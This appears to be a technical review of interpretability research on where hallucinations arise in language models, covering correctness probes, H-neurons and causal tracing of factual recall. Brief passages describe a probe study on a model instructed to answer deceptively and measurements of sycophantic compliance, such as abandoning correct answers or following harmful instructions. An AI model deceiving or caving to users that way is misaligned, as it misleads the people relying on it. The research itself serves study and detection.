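| Hidden state at last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

All five detectors easily find unassociated hallucinations, but none reliably finds associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. Among the subjects with the fewest page views, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 5% were correct. Among those with the most, 52% were correct and 14% were associated hallucinations.

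A single overall score can hide this weakness. About 84% of the Llama model's errors were unassociated. If one detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on those and 0.69 on the rest, its AUROC over all errors would be

$$0.84 \times 0.93 + 0.16 \times 0.69 \approx 0.89$$

A layer map made with such a detector would mostly show where the model failed to recall anything about the subject. It would be a poor guide to errors in which recall worked normally but produced the wrong fact.

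Several details of the study qualify this conclusion. The last-token probe read only the final layer at the end of the prompt, although middle layers and the answer are often more informative. It still scored 0.69 on associated hallucinations, well above the 0.49 for answer probability, so the hidden state does contain some additional signal. Because the cut-off is an average, some correct answers depend on the subject less than the cut-off requires, and the "unassociated" class may include errors that involve a fair amount of recall.

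Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined a second property that a probe might detect, the model's judgement of its own answer. Lu asked four models questions about mathematics and film casts, then asked whether each answer was correct, and kept only confident verdicts. Lu took the hidden states from the answer, before asking the second question. Because models' verdicts mostly match the actual correctness of their answers, a probe trained on correctness could be detecting either property. Correct answers that the model labels wrong, and wrong answers that it labels correct, help distinguish the two.

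A simplified version of Lu's model shows how a probe can go wrong. Suppose a correct answer shifts the hidden state by a vector $c$ and a wrong one by $-c$, while endorsement shifts it by $j$ and rejection by $-j$. The average state is then $c + j$ for correct, endorsed answers and $-c - j$ for wrong, rejected ones, and the direction between them is $2(c + j)$. Wrong answers that the model endorses average $j - c$, and correct answers that it rejects average $c - j$. Along the direction, the first group scores higher than the second by

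$$2(c + j) \cdot 2(j - c) = 4\left(\lVert j \rVert^2 - \lVert c \rVert^2\right)$$

If endorsement shifts the state more than correctness does, the probe ranks the wrong answers above the correct ones.

Lu computed directions from correctness labels alone, using either mathematics or films, and tested each on the other subject. In all eight tests, the direction ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for that mistaken order. A direction fitted to endorsement also transferred between the subjects, but after Lu separated the effects of endorsement and correctness, the correctness direction did not. Successful transfer is therefore not enough to show that a probe detects truth.

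These tests used average differences between groups of states rather than fully trained probes, and they covered questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. They don't measure how often a model's judgement of its own answer conflicts with the answer's correctness in ordinary use.

### Information that reaches the output

A probe can recover the right answer from a model that gives the wrong one even when the later layers have not lost the information. In the logic test of Villuri and colleagues, for example, the smallest model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, although "no" was correct for half of them. A probe at layer 18 still separated true from false conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

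However, the difference between the model's final logits for "yes" and "no" also separated true conclusions from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.89. The difference was larger for true conclusions but positive for every conclusion, so the model always chose "yes". Most of the information had reached the output, and the errors came mainly from a constant bias towards "yes". A single correction to the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For a model with eight billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the logit difference.

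Other comparisons also find that much of a probe's signal is available at the output. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the raw probe signal across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to output information raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for one model and 0.060 for another. The gains were 0.004 or less on a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, but output information alone already scored close to the maximum there.

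The size of a probe's advantage also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Correctness Is a Direction* that a direction in the hidden states detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answer's probability. A model's bias towards certain words can distort that probability, so Villuri and colleagues recommend also comparing probes with output scores corrected for this bias.

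Probes can still help detect errors despite these results, since hidden states add information beyond the output on several tasks. But a high score at layer 20 may only mean that the model's eventual confidence is already readable there, not that the error starts there. For locating an error, the layers where a probe outperforms the output are more interesting than those where its raw score is highest.

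### Probes on a model that did not write the answer

A probe can also detect errors from the hidden states of a model that did not write the answer, as Mrykhin and Malykh's results suggested. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had an *observer model* read news articles, each followed by a sentence another model had written about it. Some of these sentences contained an invented detail. A linear probe on the observer's hidden state at the final full stop reached F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97 on two news datasets, where 1 means no missed errors or false alarms. It scored 0.75 on short stories that ended in a logical contradiction, such as a bald character going for a haircut.

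The researchers had prompted a model to write those false sentences, which may make them easier to detect than natural errors. Rathmayr and colleagues used ordinary responses from six language models. Probes on four observer models detected responses that the source text didn't support, with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Leaving one language model's responses out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02. When the researchers asked the observer models whether a response was supported, their answers gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728.

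An observer model's hidden states depend only on its own weights and the text it reads. Suppose one model writes a false sentence because it misread the article, and another writes the same sentence because it relied on outdated training data. The observer's states will be identical in both cases. If a probe trained on these states works best at layer 17, the observer represents the conflict between the sentence and the article at that layer. Researchers can't infer from this which layer of either writing model produced the sentence.

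This problem also affects probes on the model that wrote the answer. A decoder-only transformer computes the same hidden states for a given text whether it generated the text or a user pasted it in. It computes the state at an answer's last token only after choosing that token, so this state cannot have caused the answer. The peak that Orgad and colleagues found at the exact answer is a good place to detect an error, but the error has already happened by the end of the answer.

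Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, probed hidden states at the end of the question to avoid reading the answer. They tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own states or another model's. On factual questions, another model's states worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models tested. But two models are either both right or both wrong on about 80% of these questions, so a probe can use one model's difficulties to predict another's.

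Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own states had a small advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was absent in early layers, became reliable from about layers 10 to 15, and grew towards the final layers. On mathematics, own states had no consistent advantage at any depth.

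This comparison is better evidence about location than a single model's layer map because it subtracts what any capable reader could infer from the question. However, the remaining signal is weak. In a version of the test that included a larger fourth model, using a model's own states raised the AUROC on TriviaQA by 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. The reported percentages imply that the resulting scores for the three original models were only about 0.50 to 0.57. These questions are difficult by design, since the usual signs of difficulty no longer help, but they leave little private information for locating the source of errors precisely.

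### Signals that the model does not use

Even if a probe reads real information from the model's own states, later layers may ignore it. *Amnesic probing*, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests this by removing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In the simplest case, a probe with weights $w$ reads a hidden state $h$ through the product $w \cdot h$. The researcher replaces the state with

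$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

so that $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every input. The probe can then no longer distinguish the inputs, while everything at right angles to $w$ stays the same. Since another direction may carry the same information, researchers often have to train a new probe and repeat the removal. Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe could read a property did not reliably indicate how much the model depended on it.

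*Decodability is Not Causality* applies a finer version of this test to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. The model judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively, and a probe at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separately trained network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of learned directions, or *features*. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and strength $f_i$, the probe's score is approximately

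$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

The 16,384 features were ranked in two ways: by how closely each direction aligned with the probe, measured by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in each $f_i$. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but 88 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were not among the 100 to which the model's choice was most sensitive.

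Next, they removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features from the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap was smaller in other checks. For example, when they chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, removing the shared features flipped 12% of answers and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

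The results also support a limited defence of probes. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, so the model did depend on some of the information the probe detected. The ranking by alignment was poor partly because it left out each feature's strength, $f_i$. A feature can align almost perfectly with the probe's direction and still contribute nothing if its strength is usually close to zero. The 16 features selected by both alignment and strength flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 selected by alignment alone.

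A probe's accuracy does not reveal this problem. The researchers also trained logistic regressions with different penalties, all at least 98% accurate on their training data. The most strongly penalised one shared only about four of its 30 most important features with the unpenalised one. Similarly accurate probes can therefore rank mostly different features as important in the same layer. The study covers one model, mainly one layer, and True/False judgements under an instruction to deceive, so its percentages may not apply to errors in free answers, such as naming the wrong city.

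## Can hallucination be traced to a small set of neurons?

Most probes take a whole hidden state as input, so they can trace an error to a layer and a token at best. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons. They reported that a set of fewer than one in a thousand of a model's MLP neurons can predict factual hallucinations, and that changing the activity of these *H-neurons* changes the model's behaviour.

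A claim to have found the neurons behind hallucination can mean three things. *Detection* requires that the neurons predict errors in new answers better than an equal number of random neurons. *Control* requires that silencing them reduces hallucination more than silencing random neurons does, without damaging the model's other abilities. *Unique location* requires that no other neurons could take their place. The evidence is good for detection but weaker for control and unique location.

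### From activity to a short list

Gao and colleagues scored each neuron with a measure called CETT. It compares the length of the vector that neuron $j$ adds, its activation $z_j$ times its fixed vector $d_j$, with the length of the MLP's whole output:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert z_j d_j \rVert}{\lVert \sum_k z_k d_k \rVert}$$

If a neuron has an activation of 3 and a vector of length 0.2, and the layer's output has length 12, its CETT is 0.6/12, or 0.05. The measure ignores direction, so a neuron that pushes the model towards the right answer can score the same as one that pushes it towards a wrong one.

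Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without refusing. For each reply, they averaged every neuron's CETT over the answer tokens, and separately over the remaining tokens. They gave the label 1 only to the answer-token averages from wrong replies. This labelling discourages the probe from choosing neurons that are active in any factual answer, or throughout a wrong reply.

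They then fitted a logistic regression with an *L1 penalty*, which adds $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$ to the training loss. This penalty pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones, so most weights end up at exactly zero. The more common L2 penalty, which uses squared weights, barely affects weights that are already small. The H-neurons are the neurons with positive weights, meaning that larger contributions from them raise the predicted chance of a hallucination.

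The number of H-neurons depends on $\lambda$. Gao and colleagues chose the value that maximized the sum of detection accuracy and TriviaQA performance with the H-neurons suppressed. Because they selected the neurons partly so that suppressing them would do little harm on TriviaQA, a good TriviaQA score under suppression isn't independent evidence.

### Detection

For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the percentage of answers each classifier labelled correctly on TriviaQA and on questions about invented entities, such as a medicine that doesn't exist.

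| Model | H-neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA, H-neurons | TriviaQA, random | Invented, H-neurons | Invented, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 35 | 78.4 | 61.7 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 1 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 | 56.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 | 68.4 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

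On TriviaQA, the H-neurons outperform random neurons by 14 to 20 points in every model. They do worse than random neurons in just one case, Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, and that model has only about nine H-neurons.

For Gemma-3-4B, the list contains about 35 of the model's 348,160 neurons. A random set of 35 is a weak baseline if the signal is spread thinly over many neurons, and results on medical questions suggest that it is. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) varied how many neurons a probe could use from a single layer in each of four models. Selected neurons beat random ones mainly when the probe used fewer than about 50, and the difference had disappeared by about 300. In BioMistral-7B, 500 random neurons gave an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best probe and 0.769 for the whole layer. When they used an L1 penalty to select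 neurons, it kept between 1,619 and 3,806 in one layer.

Lee and colleagues found something similar for supplied answers when they probed individual numbers in the hidden state instead of MLP neurons. A probe using 100 selected numbers reached 0.919, but one using 100 random numbers still reached 0.840. The H-neurons thus efficiently summarize a signal that many other units also carry.

It is less clear how well the detector works beyond its training data. Gao and colleagues trained only on general trivia, and their classifiers still labelled 66% to 76% of biomedical answers correctly. Vaddi and Vaddi tested more distant subjects in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026): trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and faults in computer code. Their classifiers, which used a variant of CETT that does not divide by the layer's output, had an average AUROC of 0.783 when trained and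 tested on the same subject, but only 0.563 when tested on a different one.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different hallucination neurons. But their tasks also differ in form, since the trivia questions require free text, the moral ones a yes-or-no judgement, and the financial ones the sentiment of a sentence. Law and science transferred best to each other, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722, which they attribute to shared structured reasoning. Law and science were also the only multiple-choice tasks with four or five options, so the neurons may partly reflect the form of the question.

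### Neurons that can stand in for one another

An L1 penalty produces a short list of neurons even when other lists would predict just as well. Suppose neurons A and B do almost the same thing, and B's CETT is always 1% larger than A's, so $x_B = 1.01\,x_A$. Suppose also that the probe predicts best when the two together contribute $2x_A$ to its score. Many pairs of weights achieve this, including the following three.

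| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 3.92 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.98 |

The L1 penalty is lowest when B gets all the weight, so B becomes an H-neuron and A does not, although A carries the same information. If A and B were identical, every split with positive weights would have the same L1 penalty, and the one chosen would depend on details of the fitting program. With real neurons, the slight advantage that gives one of them all the weight can depend on the particular answers in the training data. The L2 penalty, by contrast, is lowest when A and B share the weight almost equally.

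Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked whether this had happened by repeating the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Detection still worked. In Gemma, nine neurons predicted wrong TriviaQA answers with an AUROC of 0.811, and eight reached 0.974 on biomedical questions. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches, four neurons reached only 0.628. The neurons may partly be detecting refusals, which Cavus and colleagues counted as wrong answers but Gao and colleagues had left out.

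They then ran three checks on Gemma's lists for the three datasets.

- **Correlation.** Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected.
- **Resampling.** They refitted the probe on five random resamples of the training data and divided the number of neurons that two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. This overlap averaged 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the dataset. For two lists of ten, 0.45 means that they share about six.
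- **Change of penalty.** Only 0% to 25% of the neurons that L1 selected were also among the equally many with the largest weights under L2.

The lists are not random, since two random lists of ten out of 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one. They look more like selections of nearly interchangeable neurons from groups that do matter. The correlation check is the weakest of the three. A correlation of 0.7 means two neurons share only about half their variance. Cavus and colleagues also give no comparable count for ordinary neurons, which may have correlated partners too among so many candidates.

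The biomedical and NQ-Open lists of H-neurons had no neuron in common, yet a probe trained on NQ-Open detected wrong biomedical answers with an AUROC of 0.809. Two separate sets of neurons can evidently carry much of the same information. The number of H-neurons also varies between studies. For the same model and dataset (TriviaQA), Gao and colleagues selected about 35, while Cavus and colleagues selected nine.

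### Control

To test whether H-neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0, which silences them, to 3. They measured compliance, meaning how often a model accepted a false premise, adopted false information from the prompt, gave up a correct answer when challenged, or followed a harmful instruction. They did not measure ordinary factual errors in these experiments. Compliance generally rose with the factor, although not always steadily. Gao and colleagues infer that H-neurons encode a tendency to go along with the user, and that hallucination is one result of this tendency.

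Their scaling experiments had no random-neuron control, but *Progress*, an online project log, describes one. Silencing H-neurons lowered compliance to 64.2% and tripling their activity raised it to 70.5%, while the same changes to random neurons left it at about 66%. This is evidence that H-neurons specifically affect compliance, but compliance is not the same as hallucination. In the test with false information in the prompt, a "compliant" model answers from the given text and so avoids a contextual hallucination.

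Cavus and colleagues measured accuracy on factual questions directly, using 500 questions per condition and five random seeds.

| Condition | Gemma, TriviaQA | MedGemma, biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons silenced | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons in the same layers | 0.482 | 0.504 |

Cavus and colleagues regard the drop in accuracy from 0.496 to 0.472 as confirmation that the neurons control hallucination, because it is statistically significant. But if the neurons caused hallucination, silencing them should raise accuracy, or at least not lower it. Doubling their activity also lowered accuracy slightly, so the pattern looks more like mild general disruption, though the study did not check whether the model's other abilities suffered. The significance test also compared the silenced model with the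 unchanged one, not with the random-neuron control. In Gemma, silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by only one percentage point more than silencing random ones, or five answers in 500.

The experiment doesn't refute Gao and colleagues either, because it tested a different set of neurons. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, while Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight. Neurons with negative weights contribute more to correct answers, so silencing them could well lower accuracy. Refusals may also affect the score. If silencing H-neurons makes a model less likely to answer, it may refuse some questions it would have got wrong and some it would have got right. Hallucinations would then become rarer while measured accuracy fell.

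Vaddi and Vaddi measured the hallucination rate itself, in three models and on 200 new questions per subject. Silencing the neurons selected for a subject raised the rate on that subject by 0.0019 ($p = 0.316$), about seven answers in 3,600. Tripling their activity lowered it by 0.0006. They conclude that H-neurons mark hallucination but are not enough to control it. Vankadaru and colleagues also found no reliable way to control hallucination. Steering the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on their measure, against 0.008 for random neurons, and none of their 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls. Some of these tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, too few to detect a modest effect.

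The best evidence so far that a small set of neurons can control hallucination comes from fabricated references. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked models for academic references and checked each author list, title, year, venue and identifier separately. To choose neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they fitted a probe with an *elastic net*, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties so that correlated neurons tend to share weight. They also used *stability selection*, which refits the probe on many subsamples and keeps the neurons it chooses repeatedly. As expected if the selected neurons cause hallucination, suppressing them made the references more accurate and amplifying them made hallucination worse. Silencing random neurons brought no improvement.

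However, the neurons that Chen and colleagues found are specific to one kind of detail. Hidden-state probes trained on one field, such as titles, scored 0.81 to 0.92 on that field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. This is evidence that some neurons contribute to wrong titles or author names in one model, not that there is a general set of hallucination neurons.

Substitutes also make failed attempts at control harder to interpret. If neuron A can substitute for neuron B, silencing B alone may change nothing even when the pair matters, so a null result for a short list of neurons does not rule out the larger group it came from. Lee and colleagues point out that a few neurons may instead cause the error while many later ones only reflect it, which would make the signal readable almost everywhere. To separate these cases, a researcher could silence the H-neurons in one run, their closest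 unselected correlates in another, and both groups in a third. If the H-neurons are the cause, silencing the correlates should do little, whereas if the two groups are substitutes, the full effect should appear only in the third run. Cavus and colleagues propose a control drawn from such correlated neurons but have not yet run it.

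## How does causal tracing find the states behind an answer?

Silencing H-neurons can show whether they affect a model's answers, but a probe has to identify them first. Causal tracing searches the hidden states at every token and layer without a probe. The researcher corrupts the tokens of the prompt's subject until the model loses the right answer, then restores one original state at a time and records which ones bring the answer back.

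### Three runs

Meng and colleagues run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the *clean run*, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the *corrupted run*, they add random noise to the layer-0 states of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary layer-0 states, so little information about the landmark survives.
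3. In the *restored run*, they add the same noise but overwrite the hidden state at one token and layer with the saved clean one. All later layers then compute as usual from this mixture of noisy and clean states.

Let $P(o)$ be the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}(o)$ its probability after restoring the state $h$. The *total effect* is the probability lost to the noise, and the *indirect effect* of $h$ is the part that restoring $h$ wins back:

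$$\text{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \text{IE} = P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced the Space Needle prompt through GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise, so the total effect was 0.922. Suppose that restoring one state at the end of "Needle" raises the probability to 0.60. The indirect effect is then 0.599, and the fraction recovered is

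$$\frac{P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o)}{P(o) - P_*(o)} = \frac{0.60 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} \approx 0.65$$

A state at "is" that raised the probability only to 0.003 would recover about 0.002 of the lost probability. Repeating this measurement for every token and layer gives a map of the states that matter most for the answer.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, using ten samples of noise for each. On average, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, and they report the total effect as 18.6 percentage points. Tracing a wrong answer needs a different set-up, because the clean run doesn't contain the right answer to restore.

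The states with large indirect effects lay in two regions. The *late site*, at the last token of the prompt in the last layers, is unsurprising because restoring that token's final state must restore the answer completely. The *early site* is at the last subject token, in the middle layers. Its average effect peaked at layer 15, at 8.7 points, almost half the total effect. So in the Space Needle prompt, a state at "Needle" already carries much of what the model needs to answer "Seattle", although five more words follow.

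Restoring only the MLP outputs at the last subject token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for restoring only the attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, with an effect of about 8 points around layer 32.

The average map hides differences between facts. When the researchers chose the most effective layer at the last subject token separately for each fact, the restored probability averaged 19.5%, compared with about 17% at layer 15. Some of that gain comes from picking the highest of many noisy values, but some facts clearly depart from the average pattern. For "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows Media Player", the decisive tokens were "Mitsubishi" and "Windows", which already provide most of the information the model needs.

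When Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject, the early site stayed at the last subject token. This suggests that the last subject token doesn't stand out merely because it is the last one with noise.

A restored state at "Needle" may already contain the fact, or it may only give later MLPs at that token the input they need to add it. Meng and colleagues distinguished these cases with the *severed-MLP test*, in which they restored the state but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. If the state still restores the answer, its effect doesn't depend on those MLPs.

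States in the lowest layers lost their effect under this test, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention outputs instead produced no such difference between low and high layers. The results suggest that MLPs in the middle layers turn a representation of the name "Space Needle" into information about the landmark. The test doesn't show that these MLPs are the only place the model could retrieve the fact from.

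### Blocking attention between tokens

Causal tracing finds states that hold useful information, but not when the information moves to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this with *attention knockout*. An attention head computes a score $s_{ij}$ for how much token $i$ should take from token $j$, then converts the scores into weights:

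$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Setting $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ makes $\alpha_{ij}$ zero, and the other weights grow so that they still sum to one. The researchers do this for every head in a layer, so that no information can pass directly from $j$ to $i$ in that layer. Information could still pass in a neighbouring layer, so they block nine layers at once in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

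The experiment used about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each model. In the middle and upper layers, blocking the last token's attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. In the Space Needle prompt, the last token, "of", would first collect the information that the answer should be a city, and later collect information about the landmark.

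Geva and colleagues used further tests to build an account of recall in three steps.

The researchers applied the logit lens to the last subject token and measured how many of its top 50 words were related to the subject, judging by Wikipedia passages about it. The share of related words rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark". Removing the outputs of ten early MLPs at this token cut the share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. These early MLPs therefore seem to add many facts about the subject, whichever one the question asks for.

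Attention carries information about the relation from the other words to the last token. This is the earlier of the two transfers that knockout revealed.

**Extraction of the answer.** Attention heads at the last token then extract the relevant fact from the enriched subject. In 68% of prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's eventual answer first in the attention output of at least one layer. For MLPs, the figure was 31%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure from 68% to 30%.

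This account gives attention a larger role than Meng and colleagues did when they proposed that MLPs recall the fact and attention copies it to the end of the prompt. When an attention layer extracted an answer, the logit lens had ranked that answer only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state. Geva and colleagues conclude that the heads select the answer from many candidates. They also found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer in 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, so some factual knowledge may lie in attention heads. The evidence from the ranks is weaker, since the logit lens can miss information that a state holds in another form.

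### The two sites in later models

Meng and colleagues found similar maps for GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although early attention at the last subject token mattered more in those models than in GPT-2 XL. Later studies have mostly found both sites again, but not always in the same modules.

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) applied causal tracing to three multilingual models. EuroLLM had an early MLP site at the last subject token. So did mT5, which has a separate *encoder* for reading the input, but its site extended across all the encoder's layers. XGLM had no such MLP site. All three had a late site, but MLPs contributed to it as well as attention. Information also moved in a different order in EuroLLM and mT5, where words outside the subject affected the answer in both early and late layers, instead of mainly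 before the subject did.

They also copied the last token's state from an English prompt into prompts in other languages. In the two decoder-only models, this state first encoded which relation to look up and only later which language to answer in. The subject's enriched representation was largely independent of language.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They found that restoring early MLP outputs helped most in GPT and LLaMA models, while restoring early attention outputs also had large effects in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen. They conclude that the Qwen-based models store many facts in early attention layers.

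Choe and colleagues' own severing test does not support this conclusion. They froze the layers with the most concentrated effects in four small models. Freezing MLP layers cut the indirect effect by 70% to 89%, but freezing attention layers cut it by only 8% in the Qwen model and not at all in the Qwen-based DeepSeek model. They suggest that information can bypass a frozen attention layer, so they zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers instead. Removing early attention this way greatly reduced the share of subject-related words among the model's top predictions.

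That result has another possible explanation. Early attention has to bring "Space" to "Needle" before an MLP can recognise the landmark, so removing that attention would prevent recall even if the MLPs stored every fact. This would also explain why freezing attention later, when the state already combines both words, does little damage. The experiments show that early attention is important in these models, but not that it stores the facts.

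*Diffusion language models* fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and every token can use the words on both sides. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, with two ordinary transformers of similar size. All four had an early site, mainly in MLPs at the last subject token, and a late site dominated by attention. Early attention also made a smaller contribution in Qwen2.5, one of the ordinary transformers, and in Dream, which started from Qwen2.5's weights.

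The early site was weaker in the diffusion models. Among facts on which the models were similarly confident, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as that of its counterpart, LLaMA-3. Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen2.5's. Park and Jo infer that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

The state at a subject's last token can be specific to the year in the prompt, rather than containing a fixed set of facts about the subject. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) tested four models with seven to eight billion parameters on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They copied the state at the last subject token from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year. This made the answer for the first year more likely and the answer for the second less likely, while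 answers for other years changed little.

Attention knockout showed that information about the year reached the answer by two routes. It moved to the subject's tokens in the early to middle layers, and directly to the last token from the middle layers onward. Both routes were active for most prompts. This fits the general account of enrichment and extraction, but mapping only the subject's states would miss the direct route.

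### Noise or another subject

The corrupted run determines what tracing can find, because restoring a state helps only if that state holds information the corruption destroyed. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared corrupting the prompt with noise and with *symmetric token replacement*, which swaps the subject for a similar one. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher tests which states from the first prompt bring back "Paris".

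On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear MLP peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. It was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap, depending on how many layers were restored together.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise partly breaks the model's normal mechanisms, because its training included no such inputs. Their evidence comes from a different task in GPT-2 small, completing "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain late heads normally give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After noise was added to the second "John", they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other. When the second "John" was swapped instead, they kept their usual pattern with the names reversed. Restoring the earlier heads that influence their attention fully recovered the model's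 preference for the correct name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

However, the higher peak with noise isn't necessarily an artefact. Noise removes almost all information about the subject, including that it is a landmark, while swapping one landmark for another preserves that fact. Restoring a state that only narrows the answer to "some city with a famous tower" could therefore help after noise but not after a swap. Zhang and Nanda also found the sharper peak with swaps in some arithmetic tasks, so noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak.

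Swapping is usually better for finding out why a model answers "Seattle" instead of another city. It also lets researchers choose which part of the question to trace, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces the landmark, while replacing "in the city of" with "in the country of" traces the kind of answer required. The two prompts need the same number of tokens, which can be hard to arrange. Noise avoids this difficulty but must be strong enough. When Meng and colleagues reduced it to one standard deviation, the total effect became too small to distinguish the contributions of individual states.

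### Probability or logit difference

Researchers can measure how far an answer recovers by its probability or by its *logit difference*, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. The choice of measure can change which token appears most important. Zhang and Nanda compared the summed effects of MLPs at the last subject token with those at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio of last to middle tokens, by probability | Ratio of last to middle tokens, by logit difference |
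|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject was corrupted with noise and effects were measured by logit difference, the last subject token contributed less than the middle ones. The early site is therefore much less concentrated on one token than it appears when effects are measured by probability.

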